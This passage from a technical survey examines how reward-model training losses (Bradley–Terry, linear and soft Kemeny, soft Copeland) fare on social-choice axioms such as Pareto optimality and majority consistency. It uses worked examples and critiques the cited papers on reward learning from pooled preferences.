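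The running times are even weaker evidence about Bradley–Terry training in general. Fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward is a logistic regression, and standard solvers can handle 3,000 pairs and 768 features in seconds, so the 2,979-second running time reflects the choice of optimiser.

LP3 differs from ordinary training in its labels, loss, effective limit on θ and slack penalty, and the experiments change all four at once. A more informative baseline would have been the majority-label hinge loss alone, with the same margin and limits but no slack. If that baseline did as well as LP3, a developer who intends to deploy only θ could leave the slack out of the fit and use it only to measure how far the voters' preferences are from anything the features can express.

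## Can the Kemeny and Copeland rules be trained as differentiable losses?

Nasipuri and colleagues' LP3 adds up the sizes of its shortfalls because counting the reversed pairs exactly can take too long. The Kemeny rule is based on such a count. It outputs the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, where a disagreement is one voter's preference on one pair that the ranking reverses. Ge and colleagues adapt it to linear rewards by choosing the best feasible ranking. They call the result linear Kemeny, and they point out that it has the same form as ordinary training:

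L(θ) = Σ n(a, b) · 1[r(b) > r(a)].

The last factor is 1 when b has the higher reward and 0 otherwise, so the loss function ℓ is a step. A reversed vote costs 1 whether the gap in reward is tiny or huge. A step is not convex, and the theorem that makes Bradley–Terry training fail both PO and PMC therefore does not cover it. (The zero vector would tie all the candidates at no cost, so the rule must consider only parameter vectors that produce a ranking without ties.)

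### What linear Kemeny keeps and loses

Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC because a feasible ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair has the fewest possible disagreements on each pair, so no other ranking can have a lower total. In the six-candidate example, the rule therefore outputs the majority's ranking and keeps c′ above c, however close the two are. Linear Kemeny also satisfies separability, which requires that if two groups of voters each produce the same output ranking, the combined group produces it too.

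But Ge and colleagues prove that it fails PO and majority consistency. Their example has twenty candidates, seven features and six voters. The scales of the features sort the candidates into seven groups, and all the voters agree on the order of the groups. Within each group, the order depends on which of two parameters is larger:

- The first group has two candidates, and candidate 1 beats candidate 2 when θ₁ > θ₂.
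- Each of the other six groups has three candidates in a row, with the middle one halfway between its neighbours. The order of the second group depends on whether θ₂ > θ₃, that of the third on whether θ₃ > θ₄, and so on up to θ₇ > θ₁.

These seven inequalities form a cycle, so no parameter vector can satisfy them all. Every voter satisfies six of them and breaks one. All six voters satisfy θ₁ > θ₂, and each breaks a different one of the rest.

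The output must also break at least one inequality. Breaking θ₁ > θ₂ reverses one pair on which all six voters agree, adding 6 disagreements. Breaking any other inequality reverses three pairs, each with a vote of five to one, adding 3 × (5 − 1) = 12. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks candidate 2 first, although every voter ranks candidate 1 first. Its output has 24 disagreements in total, while each voter's own ranking has 30.

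In linear Kemeny, unlike in Bradley–Terry training, the distance between candidates doesn't affect the result. The number of comparisons that point the same way still does, so three nearly unanimous pairs outweigh one unanimous pair here. A developer could impose PO as a constraint, as LCPO does, but the rule would no longer be separable.

### The cost of minimising the count

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of candidates. Ge and colleagues suggest checking every ranking for feasibility and counting its disagreements, which takes exponential time.

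When the number of features is small and fixed, a developer can list just the feasible rankings. With two features, the ranking changes as θ turns through a full circle only when θ is perpendicular to the difference between two candidates, so m candidates have at most m(m − 1) feasible rankings, or 3,998,000 for 2,000 candidates. Each change usually swaps a single pair, so updating the count takes little work. With three features and candidates in general position, the number of rankings is about m⁴/4, or 4 trillion for 2,000 candidates. The exponent grows with the number of features, which rules out enumeration for the 768 features in the Habermas Machine experiments.

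The problem is then the same as fitting a linear classifier with as few errors as possible, where each vote for a over b is a data point x_a − x_b that should lie on the positive side of a hyperplane through the origin. It is also NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow, even if the majority graph has no cycles.

### Why a convex loss cannot stand in for the count

Training a classifier poses a similar difficulty, so developers usually minimise a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, instead of the number of errors. This is safe when the convex loss is consistent, meaning that any sequence of models that brings the convex loss to its minimum also minimises the number of errors. Many convex losses are consistent for two-class problems.

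*On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) shows that this does not carry over to ranking. Minimising pairwise disagreement is NP-hard even when each candidate's reward can be set freely, because it includes the minimum-weight feedback arc set problem. Computers can minimise most convex functions efficiently, so a consistent convex loss would generally give an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

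They also prove that common convex losses fail on easy data. They call data low-noise if, whenever x beats y and y beats z, the margin of x over z is at least the sum of the other two margins. For example, suppose a data set has these labels:

- 30 prefer x to y, and none prefer y to x.
- 2 prefer y to z, and none prefer z to y.
- 100 prefer x to z, and 60 prefer z to x.

The margins are 30, 2 and 40, so the data are low-noise, and the ranking with the fewest disagreements is x, y, z. A Bradley–Terry fit with free rewards gives x 0.56, z 0 and y −2.19. It ranks z above y, although y won both of their comparisons. The fitted reward for y is low because y lost to x thirty times, while z's is close to x's because z won 60 of their comparisons. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change the fitted rewards.

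The hardness argument assumes that P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari) removes that assumption and covers every convex loss on the rewards, using an example with only three candidates. Suppose a fifth of the feedback gives the full ranking x > y > z and the rest records only that z beats x. The majorities form a cycle whose strongest link is z over x, so the best rankings, y > z > x and z > x > y, each reverse one of the other two links.

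If a convex loss were consistent, the rewards that nearly minimise it would produce exactly these two rankings. Because the loss is convex, it would stay near its minimum as we moved gradually from nearly minimising rewards for the first ranking to nearly minimising rewards for the second. But x starts below y and ends above it, so somewhere the two tie, with z above both or below both. Breaking that tie in one direction or the other gives a ranking that is not one of these two, which contradicts the assumption.

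Using a nonconvex loss does not avoid the computational problem. *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) contains the broader result that, unless P = NP, no method that replaces the disagreement count with another loss can be both consistent and computable in polynomial time. These are worst-case results, which matter little when rewards are unconstrained and each prompt has only a few responses.

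Duchi and colleagues propose a loss that is consistent on low-noise data. It is linear in the reward gaps, with a penalty that keeps the rewards bounded, and it ranks candidates by the sum of their margins against the others. When every pair has the same number of votes, this is the Borda order. After training on 160,000 pairs from a set of 100,000 film ratings, its average test loss was 0.461, compared with 0.474 for both the logistic and hinge losses. In the journal version, *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) recommend aggregating many people's comparisons for each query before computing the loss. Majority labels are one form of aggregation.

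### Soft Kemeny

A step function also gives gradient descent nothing to follow, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the step with a smooth curve. For one label on a pair, let Δ = r(a) − r(b), and let y be 1 if the annotator preferred a and −1 if the annotator preferred b. The soft Kemeny loss is

σ(−yΔ/τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

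The loss σ(−yΔ/τ) is near 0 when the rewards agree strongly with the label y and near 1 when they disagree strongly. The developer chooses the temperature τ, a positive number that sets how sharp the transition is. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is −(y/τ) · σ · (1 − σ), so gradient descent on a label always pushes the gap in the direction that label favors.

An and colleagues prove that, for fixed rewards without ties, the average soft loss approaches the share of reversed labels as τ falls to zero. They also prove that if the parameters that minimize this loss converge as τ falls to zero, and the limiting parameters give rewards without ties, their ranking disagrees with as few labels as any ranking the model can produce.

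If each candidate's reward can be set freely, the infimum of the soft Kemeny loss equals the Kemeny minimum at every temperature τ, so finding it is as hard as solving the Kemeny problem. Suppose we divide each reward by τ, add independent standard Gumbel noise, and rank the candidates by the results. Then b ranks above a with probability σ((r(b) − r(a))/τ). The total soft loss is therefore the expected number of disagreements of this random ranking, which cannot be lower than the number for the best ranking. Spreading the rewards farther apart in the best order brings the loss as close to that minimum as desired.

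With linear rewards, the loss depends on θ and τ only through θ/τ. If θ can have any length, halving τ therefore halves the best θ and leaves the ranking unchanged. As τ goes to zero, the best θ tends to the zero vector, which ties every candidate, and the theorem excludes that case.

The ranking that stays fixed can be the wrong one. Take a single feature and two prompts. Five annotators compare responses with feature values 20 and 0, and four of them prefer the one at 20. Five other annotators compare responses at 1 and 0, and all of them prefer the one at 0. A positive θ reverses 1 + 5 = 6 votes and a negative θ reverses 4, so linear Kemeny chooses a negative θ. The soft loss is

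1 + 3σ(−20θ/τ) + 5σ(θ/τ).

The soft Kemeny loss has a minimum of 3.80 at θ ≈ 0.19τ, while a large negative θ only brings it down to 4. Soft Kemeny training therefore reverses the unanimous preference at every temperature. A small positive θ is enough to get the distant pair almost entirely right, and it leaves the close pair near a tie, which adds half a vote per annotator to the loss instead of a whole one. Replacing the step with a sloped function makes the loss depend on distance in feature space again.

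Fixing the length of θ solves this problem. If θ can only be 1 or −1, the soft loss is lower at −1 when τ is below about 0.72. Weight decay does not help, because it shortens θ, which keeps close pairs near a tie.

### Soft Copeland

An and colleagues define a second loss that is meant to reproduce the Copeland rule. It first turns the gap in reward into a score between −1 and 1,

s(Δ) = tanh(β · (σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)),

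where a larger β makes the score level off sooner. The loss for one label is

−y · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ².

As with majority labels, the loss may have no finite minimum without the quadratic penalty. The slope with respect to Δ is

−y · (β/τ) · p(1 − p) · sech²(β(p − 1/2)) + λΔ, with p = σ(Δ/τ).

The paper supports the link to Copeland with two theorems. The first shows that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest at a finite gap whose sign matches the majority's preference. The Bradley–Terry loss also gets the sign right for a single pair but does not reproduce Copeland across many pairs, so this property isn't enough to give Copeland. The second shows that as β grows and τ shrinks, the average of s(r(a) − r(b)) over a's opponents approaches a's wins minus its losses. But these are wins and losses under the learned rewards, so they only restate a's position in the learned ranking. The theorem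 holds for any rewards without ties, including badly trained ones, so it doesn't show how the ranking relates to the votes.

The paper does not work out what minimising the sum over many pairs does, but this can be calculated directly. Suppose that rewards are free and every pair has the same number of labels. Let M(a, b) be the share of voters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. The expected total loss is then the sum, over all pairs, of

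−M(a, b) · s(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) · (r(a) − r(b))².

When λ is very small, the rewards can spread out until every score s is close to its limit, tanh(β/2) or −tanh(β/2). Ranking a pair with the majority then lowers the total loss in proportion to the pair's margin, and ranking it against the majority raises the loss by the same amount. The best ranking therefore reverses the smallest total margin. This is Kemeny's objective, because the number of votes a ranking contradicts equals a constant plus the total margin, in votes, of the majorities it reverses.

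When λ is very large, all the gaps are small and s is almost a straight line with slope β/(4τ). Setting the derivatives to zero gives

r(a) ≈ β/(4τλm) · Σ M(a, b),

where m is the number of candidates and the sum runs over a's opponents. This is the Borda order, for the same reason as in Duchi and colleagues' linear loss.

An example with five candidates separates the three rules. Candidate a beats b, c and d. Candidate b beats c, c beats d, and d beats b. Candidates b, c and d all beat e, and e beats a. Every margin is 8 percentage points (54 per cent to 46), except that e beats a by 72 points (86 per cent to 14). A mix of complete rankings can produce these shares.

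| Candidate | Copeland score | Sum of margins, in points |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −48 |
| b, c and d | 2 each | 0 each |
| e | 1 | 48 |

Copeland ranks a first and e last, while Borda ranks e first and a last. Several rankings, including e, a, b, c, d, tie as the Kemeny optimum. Each puts e above a and reverses margins totalling 32 points. Any ranking that puts a above e, as Copeland does, reverses at least 80 points.

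The soft Copeland loss never ranks a first in this example, whatever the values of β, τ and λ. If a's reward exceeded e's by Δ at the minimum, swapping the two rewards would leave the penalty unchanged. With margins in points, the pair of a and e would lower the loss by 144 · s(Δ), and the pairs that involve b, c or d would raise it by at most 96 · s(Δ). The loss would fall overall, so the original rewards could not be a minimum. A tie between a and e is also impossible, because raising e's reward slightly and lowering a's by the same amount would reduce the loss.

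A loss computed separately for each label cannot reproduce Copeland. Its expected value is proportional to the vote shares, so a margin of 72 points always counts nine times as much as a margin of 8, while Copeland counts them equally. To reproduce Copeland, a developer has to convert the shares into majority labels before computing the loss. Saturating the reward gap afterwards does not have the same effect. Separability also rules out a per-label loss. Any rule that scores each ranking by summing penalties over votes is separable, apart from how it handles ties, and Ge and colleagues show that Copeland is not.

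### The experiments

An and colleagues test the losses on synthetic votes over five, seven or nine alternatives, with one free reward for each. They draw labels from four kinds of preferences: consistent, consistent with sharp differences, nearly tied, and cyclic. In a second experiment, each label comes from one of several hidden groups with different values, and the group sizes vary. They measure agreement with the Copeland winner, the number of pairs ordered differently from a Kemeny ranking, and whether the method ranks a Condorcet winner first when there is one.

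The paper reports its results in graphs, without tables of numbers. Soft Kemeny came consistently closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry training did, and it always ranked the Condorcet winner first in the experiment with hidden groups. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority. Bradley–Terry training often missed the Condorcet winner and missed the Copeland winner on cyclic and nearly tied votes.

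These tests cannot distinguish soft Copeland from a smooth version of Kemeny. Both rules rank a Condorcet winner first when one exists. Without one, they can give different rankings, but a test would need margins of very different sizes to show the difference, as in the example with a and e.

An and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry training stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in all four settings, including those with consistent preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the chance of preferring one alternative to another rises with the difference in their utility, as is usual, the Borda and Kemeny rankings both order alternatives by utility. A converged fit with plenty of labels for every pair should then recover the Kemeny ranking. The gap in the consistent settings may come from too few labels, unequal sampling of pairs or incomplete optimisation, which could also exaggerate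 the gap in the other settings.

### Two papers, two sets of axioms

An and colleagues also list which axioms each method satisfies, in a table that they describe as covering linear reward learning and drawing on the paper by Ge and colleagues. The two papers contradict each other on PO:

| Method | PO in An and colleagues' table | PO with free rewards | PO with linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
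| Bradley–Terry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority-only rules | Yes | Some, including Copeland | None |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column contains the theorems of Ge and colleagues, and the middle column contains standard results about voting rules that can output any ranking. The entries in the new table mostly fit free rewards, which the experiments also used. Even for free rewards, the table overstates what majority-only rules satisfy. It credits them with PO, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, but the category includes any rule that depends only on majority directions. A rule that always outputs the candidates in alphabetical order fits that description and fails all three.

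The table's entries for Kemeny do not fit either linear or free rewards. The table lists the rule as failing majority consistency, which is true only for linear rewards, and as satisfying PO, which is true only for free rewards. It also lists Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner, which contradicts the majority consistency entry because a majority's first choice is always a Condorcet winner.

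Soft Copeland satisfies Pareto optimality for any positive λ when each candidate's reward can be set independently and every pair has the same number of labels. If every voter prefers a to b, then a's margin against every other candidate is at least as large as b's, so if b had the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would lower the loss.

Whether soft Copeland satisfies majority consistency depends on its settings, although the table marks it as satisfying the property unconditionally. In the example with five people voting on colours, three rank blue first. With β = 4 and τ = 1, the loss ranks blue first when λ is below about 0.37 and red first when λ is larger. With linear rewards, neither soft loss is guaranteed to satisfy Pareto optimality, and in the example with feature values 20 and 1, soft Kemeny reverses a unanimous preference.

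### Training on an almost flat loss

A smooth loss is easy to add to existing training code because it needs only the usual labels and a gradient, but reaching a good minimum is difficult. The following table gives the size of one label's gradient with respect to the reward gap between two candidates, with τ = 1, β = 4 and without the soft Copeland penalty. A negative gap means that the rewards contradict the label.

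| Gap in favour of the labelled winner | Bradley–Terry | Soft Kemeny | Soft Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

An and colleagues present the soft Kemeny loss as a good match for counting disagreements because its gradient vanishes on pairs the model confidently ranks correctly. The gradient also vanishes on pairs the model confidently ranks wrongly, whereas the Bradley–Terry gradient is largest on those pairs. A counting rule has to ignore the size of an error, but this leaves gradient descent with almost no signal for correcting the worst errors.

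In the five-candidate example, suppose that training starts with the order a, b, c, d, e and a reward gap of 3 between neighbours. The strongest preference in the data is for e over a, but a starts 12 above e, so the push from this preference is only about 0.000004 per voter. The preferences for a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e each push their pairs further apart with a strength of about 0.004. As the rewards spread out, the push from e over a shrinks further, and training settles on a ranking that reverses 80 points of margin, although another ranking reverses only 32.

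Starting from equal rewards avoids this trap, because the soft Kemeny loss is then almost linear and the first steps move the rewards towards the Borda order, which puts e first and a last. But with linear rewards, this start can lead to the wrong answer. In the example with two prompts, gradient descent from θ = 0 moves to 0.19, where the learned rewards reverse the unanimous preference. From a start below −0.19, θ becomes ever more negative and gives the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Calauzènes and colleagues observe more generally that finding a good local optimum of a non-convex ranking loss may take a lot of computation.

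Lowering the temperature makes the loss approximate the count more closely, but it also widens the flat regions. When the gap is in the wrong direction, a gap of 1 at τ = 0.1 is as far into the flat part of the curve as a gap of 10 at τ = 1. Developers often start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually, which gives the early steps a usable gradient. This cannot guarantee the best ranking, because the problem remains NP-hard.

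Soft Copeland's penalty pulls every gap towards zero, which helps correct badly misordered pairs but also shrinks the gaps of correctly ordered ones. An and colleagues claim that one more label for a always increases a's lead if the gap is below β/(4τλ), which is 100 for β = 4, τ = 1 and λ = 0.01. Their proof mistakes the largest possible push from a label for the smallest. With these settings, the push and the penalty balance at a gap of about 2.7, and beyond that another label for a reduces a's lead.

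An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest training on a weighted sum of losses to trade Condorcet consistency against stable optimisation. For example, adding the Bradley–Terry loss to the soft Kemeny loss would keep a strong gradient on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, but would also bring back the tendency to follow the Borda order. An and Du list as an open problem how to certify which axioms a trained rule satisfies.

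A developer can easily run a partial check on a fixed data set. The check compares the number of votes the trained reward reverses with the number of votes cast against the majority on each pair, summed over all pairs. No ranking can reverse fewer votes than this sum. If the two totals are equal and the data contain no ties, the trained reward has reproduced the majority ranking and satisfies PO and PMC on that data set. A larger number of reversals is inconclusive, because a cycle or the limits of the features may have made some of the extra ones unavoidable.

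## Can a convex loss keep Pareto optimality if the reward model or the comparison data change?

Gradient descent can get stuck on a bad ranking with a non-convex loss such as soft Kemeny, so a developer might prefer to keep a convex loss and change the reward model or the comparison data instead. Hollender and Kraiczy study both changes. They prove that several richer classes of reward functions still violate PO. For linear rewards, they prove that suitable comparison data restore PO, though only in an idealised setting.

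### Written principles as voters

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and developers train on those judgments. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter with its own parameter vector v, who prefers a to b when ⟨v, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive. They call this a simplifying assumption and motivate it with the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a language model's internal features.

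Several assumptions that are doubtful when the voters are human annotators are easier to accept when the voters are principles. A judge model can easily compare the same pair under every principle, so each principle can plausibly vote on every pair. A question such as "which response is more harmful?" also leaves less room for personal taste than "which do you prefer?". The developer chooses the weights, and a principle with two thirds of the weight counts as two voters out of three.

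Anthropic reported that Constitutional AI made a model more harmless than models trained with RLHF at the same level of helpfulness. That result compares whole models, so it doesn't show that the reward model ranked one response above another whenever the first was better on every principle.

### Polynomial rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing linear rewards with more flexible polynomial ones, which can include terms such as x₁² and x₁x₂, does not guarantee PO or PMC. For any fixed degree, and for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, they construct a profile on which training violates both. The construction needs only two features and three voters, two of whom agree on everything.

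The idea is easiest to see at degree one, where the rewards are linear. Suppose that the first feature measures helpfulness and has two thirds of the weight, and that the second measures harmlessness and has one third. The four candidates are:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.876 | −2.752 | 0.87 |
| b | 1.521 | −2.041 | 0.53 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
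| c′ | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The principles disagree about every pair except c′ and c, where c′ is slightly better on both. The fitted parameter vector is about (−0.92, −0.94), so the reward falls as a response becomes more helpful or more harmless. The reward therefore ranks c above c′, reversing the only unanimous preference in the data, and it would also misrank any new pair in which one response is better on both principles.

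These positions come from first placing c′ exactly on c and letting each candidate have any reward. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest with rewards of about 0.88 for a, 0.52 for b and 0 for c. The candidates a and b are placed so that the vector (−1, −1) gives exactly these rewards. This is possible because harmlessness falls faster than helpfulness rises from c to b to a, so penalising both still ranks a first. No other linear reward matches all three values, so (−1, −1) is the unique optimum. Moving c′ very slightly towards greater helpfulness and harmlessness then changes the optimum only slightly, so c′ ends up below c.

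For degree k, the construction needs enough candidates to exclude every other polynomial. Hollender and Kraiczy place k + 1 candidates on each of k parallel lines that do not pass through c, again at points where −x₁ − x₂ equals the best free reward. Suppose another polynomial of degree k also matched all the rewards. The difference between the two would be zero at k + 1 points on each line, and therefore along the whole line. A polynomial of degree k that is zero on k parallel lines is a constant times the product of the lines' equations. The difference must also be zero at c, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the two polynomials are the same.

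PMC fails on the same profile. A linear reward based only on helpfulness produces the majority's ranking, but the trained reward ranks c above c′.

This takes k(k + 1) + 2 candidates, which is 4 for linear rewards, 112 for degree 10 and 10,102 for degree 100. The number has to grow with the degree because, with a fixed set of candidates, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one any reward. Bradley–Terry training then produces the Borda ranking, which respects unanimity. Raising the degree until the Pareto violation disappears for a given data set would leave the reward for new responses almost unconstrained.

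### Neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks. Each hidden unit computes a linear function of the two features and replaces negative values with zero, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the results. This makes the network piecewise linear, with its slope changing along one line for each hidden unit. For every width of at least two, there is a finite bound on the parameters under which training can violate PO, again with three voters.

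The proof follows the same plan, but it is harder to show that the optimal networks agree around the near-copies. The construction uses a network with parallel creases whose slope gets steeper from one strip to the next. It places enough candidates on each strip that any competing network must have three non-collinear ones in a single linear region. Three such points determine a linear function, so the competing network must match the original there. The slopes are chosen so that a network with the same number of units can produce all of them only if its creases are parallel. Every optimal network therefore has the same slope around the near-copies, and that slope ranks the unanimously preferred one lower.

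The number of candidates grows roughly with the cube of the width, from 27 for two hidden units to 1,683 for ten, although a network with ten units has only 41 parameters. The result therefore applies to networks that are small relative to their data. It also concerns the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks on fixed features and to transformers of a fixed architecture.

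### Pareto optimality over all directions

With linear voters, a comparison between a and b depends only on the difference vector x_a − x_b. Its direction determines which voters prefer a. Its length affects the loss but not the voters' choices.

PO can therefore be extended from the candidates in the data to the whole feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy call θ Pareto optimal over all directions if ⟨θ, x⟩ is positive for every direction x such that ⟨v, x⟩ is positive for every voter v. This includes directions in which no pair was compared. If all the voters agree on at least one direction, the condition requires θ to be a sum of their parameter vectors with nonnegative weights. These sums form a cone with the voters' vectors on its edges or inside it.

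The two LCPO solutions for the seven-candidate example ranked new responses differently because (10, 2, 1) lies in the voters' cone and (8, 1.5, 0.5) does not.

### Uniform directions and equal lengths

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that an ordinary convex loss does give this stronger guarantee if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. The loss must also be nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. At least two voters must have different directions, because otherwise the loss may have no minimum.

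The proof relies on symmetry. When the comparisons are distributed the same way in every direction, the loss from one voter's votes depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that voter's parameter vector. For a fixed length, a smaller angle gives a smaller loss, since θ then disagrees with the voter on fewer comparisons.

Suppose that θ violates PO, so that all the voters prefer some direction x but ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative. (If it is exactly zero, a nearby direction makes it negative.) The hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to x has all the voters on one side and θ on the other. Reflecting θ in this hyperplane keeps its length the same and brings it closer in angle to every voter. This lowers the loss for each of them, so θ was not the optimum. The published proof rotates θ gradually towards x, but a reflection gives the same result in one step.

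For the Bradley–Terry loss, the optimal θ points in the direction of the weighted average of the voters' parameter vectors, after each is scaled to length one. At the optimum, the sum of the direction vectors weighted by predicted vote shares must equal their sum weighted by actual vote shares. By symmetry, the predicted sum points along θ. Each voter's contribution to the actual sum points along that voter's parameter vector, and all the contributions have the same length before the voters' weights are applied. The weighted average always lies in the voters' cone, so θ does too.

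### Why uniform directions are not enough

If lengths depend on direction, Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for the Bradley–Terry loss with two weighted voters, using lengths that follow an ellipse. They used GPT-6 to complete the proof and then checked it themselves.

For example, suppose that eleven voters have a parameter vector at 45° and nine have one at 224°. The only directions both groups prefer are between 134° and 135°. If all difference vectors have the same length, the fitted θ points at about 49.5° and has a positive inner product with every direction up to 139.5°, including those both groups prefer. If vertical difference vectors are instead twice as long as horizontal ones, with lengths in between following an ellipse, the fitted θ points at about 42.4°. Its inner product is then positive only up to 132.4°, so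 training reverses every unanimous preference.

This happens because the vertical vectors are longer, so a smaller second parameter predicts the same vote share. The voters' preferences have not changed. Hollender and Kraiczy note that lengths may vary if they are bounded and have the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. The problem arises when comparisons are systematically longer in some directions than in others.

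### Why majority consistency still fails

PMC can also be extended to all directions by requiring ⟨θ, x⟩ to be positive whenever more than half of the voters prefer x. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that every strictly convex loss satisfying their other conditions fails this version, even with uniform directions and equal lengths.

In the six-candidate example, the voters' vectors are (1, 3) and (−1, 0). Scaling them to length one and averaging them with weights of two thirds and one third gives about (−0.12, 0.63). This average ranks c′ above c, as all the voters do, but it ranks b above a, although two thirds of the voters prefer a.

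With two groups of voters, the only reward direction that satisfies PMC over all directions is exactly that of the larger group. If helpfulness has 51 per cent of the weight and harmlessness 49, the reward must ignore harmlessness entirely, and if the weights are swapped, it must ignore helpfulness. A convex loss cannot produce this jump, because symmetry puts its optimum halfway between the two directions when the weights are equal, and a small change in the weights moves it only slightly.

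Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable in this setting, because a developer may prefer a reward that moves gradually from one principle to the other. PMC is less strict for a finite set of candidates, where many parameter vectors can produce the majority's ranking. It becomes stricter as the comparisons cover more directions and narrow the range of parameter vectors that fit.

### What a developer could change

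The developer can give all difference vectors equal length by dividing each by its length before computing the loss, which leaves every linear voter's preference unchanged. On the six-candidate profile with e = 0.1, this alone is enough to put c′ above c and rank all the other pairs as the majority does, with the Bradley–Terry optimum at about (0.27, 1.14). The short vector between c and c′ now counts as much as any other comparison.

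But the number of comparisons in each direction still matters. Suppose there are ten candidates close to a and ten close to b, spread out along the first axis, plus c and c′. Of the 231 comparisons, 190 now point along that axis, and only one is unanimous. Training on the normalised vectors gives θ ≈ (0.67, 0.37), which puts c above c′ again. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons that point in nearly the same direction puts c′ back above c.

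Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for such imbalances by applying principal component analysis to the normalised vectors, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. They also mention that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang reweighted the Bradley–Terry loss so that adding copies of a response does not distort the result. Reweighting cannot help in a direction that has no comparisons, and collecting new ones there may be impossible, because some directions in feature space may not correspond to any pair of real responses.

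These measures remain untested on real annotations. The theorem assumes a continuous distribution over all directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how large a finite sample must be. Random samples probably can't give an exact guarantee over all directions, because with three principles and 768 features, the voters' cone has at most three dimensions, and a θ fitted to randomly chosen comparisons will almost never lie exactly inside it. The error is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of features divided by the number of comparisons, which is about one half for 768 features and 3,000 comparisons. The pairs that θ reverses would mostly be those whose two options score nearly the same under the principles. PO on the pairs in the data is a weaker requirement and may still hold.

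It is also unclear what "uniform" should mean. Doubling one feature and halving the matching parameter of every voter leaves all preferences unchanged, but directions that were uniform before are no longer uniform. Training would satisfy PO in either set of coordinates but could produce different rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a feature space has a natural reference distribution, and whether guarantees should instead reflect the comparisons that matter in practice.

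The approach also assumes control over the comparisons, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out. A developer who buys an existing data set lacks that control but could still normalise and reweight the data.

### When richer features expose disagreement

The features can change too. Dong and colleagues study a reward r = g(φ), where φ maps a response to its features and g can be any function.

They compare the loss of such a reward with the lowest loss that any model could reach if it predicted every vote share exactly. Let p be the actual share of votes for one response over another, and let p_φ be the average share over all pairs that look the same to φ. Let q be the share that the fitted reward predicts. The excess loss is then exactly

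average of KL(p, p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ, q),

where KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how badly q predicts p. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from merging responses that voters distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no reward can match the remaining vote shares. The same split applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

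Their example is a cycle of three responses, each beating the next by two votes to one. If the features distinguish all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but the best reward is a three-way tie, with an agreement cost of about 0.038 when the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. If the features merge two of the responses, the agreement cost disappears, but the embedding loss rises to the same 0.038.

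The main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss with two parts. The first is twice the mean squared difference between p and p_φ, which cannot rise when new features only add distinctions. The second grows with the probability that three random responses form a cycle with clear majorities under φ. Dong and colleagues show that a lower bound on this probability cannot fall as the features get richer, though they acknowledge that the probability itself might fall. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the data and may be neither the smallest nor the largest.

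A bound that moves in two directions does not by itself establish this. In the example, the bound is 0.037 with the merged features and 0.012 with the full ones, but the actual excess loss is the same.

Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic votes, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. They computed features for the real data with two pretrained sentence encoders and fitted one score to each group of responses with the same features. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Extra features cannot raise the lowest attainable total, so this result is probably due partly to the fitting, which used gradient descent with a shrinking step size. The paper reports these results only as charts.

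They also ask whether training the features and the reward together would find the best balance. In their model, each round fits a reward and then shifts the data towards responses with high rewards. They prove that neither term has to shrink from round to round, and that the process can settle only when all the responses in the data have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose. However, the shift has no limit, such as the penalty that RLHF usually applies when a model moves too far from its starting point, so it can stop only when there are no higher rewards left to favour. The result is therefore of little use for judging what happens when features and reward are trained together on a fixed data set.

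### Where the two accounts meet

Hollender and Kraiczy show how to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss to enforce PO, but only for linear rewards and uniform comparisons of equal length, and they prove that PMC fails in that setting. Dong and colleagues incorrectly write that the reweighting enforces both.

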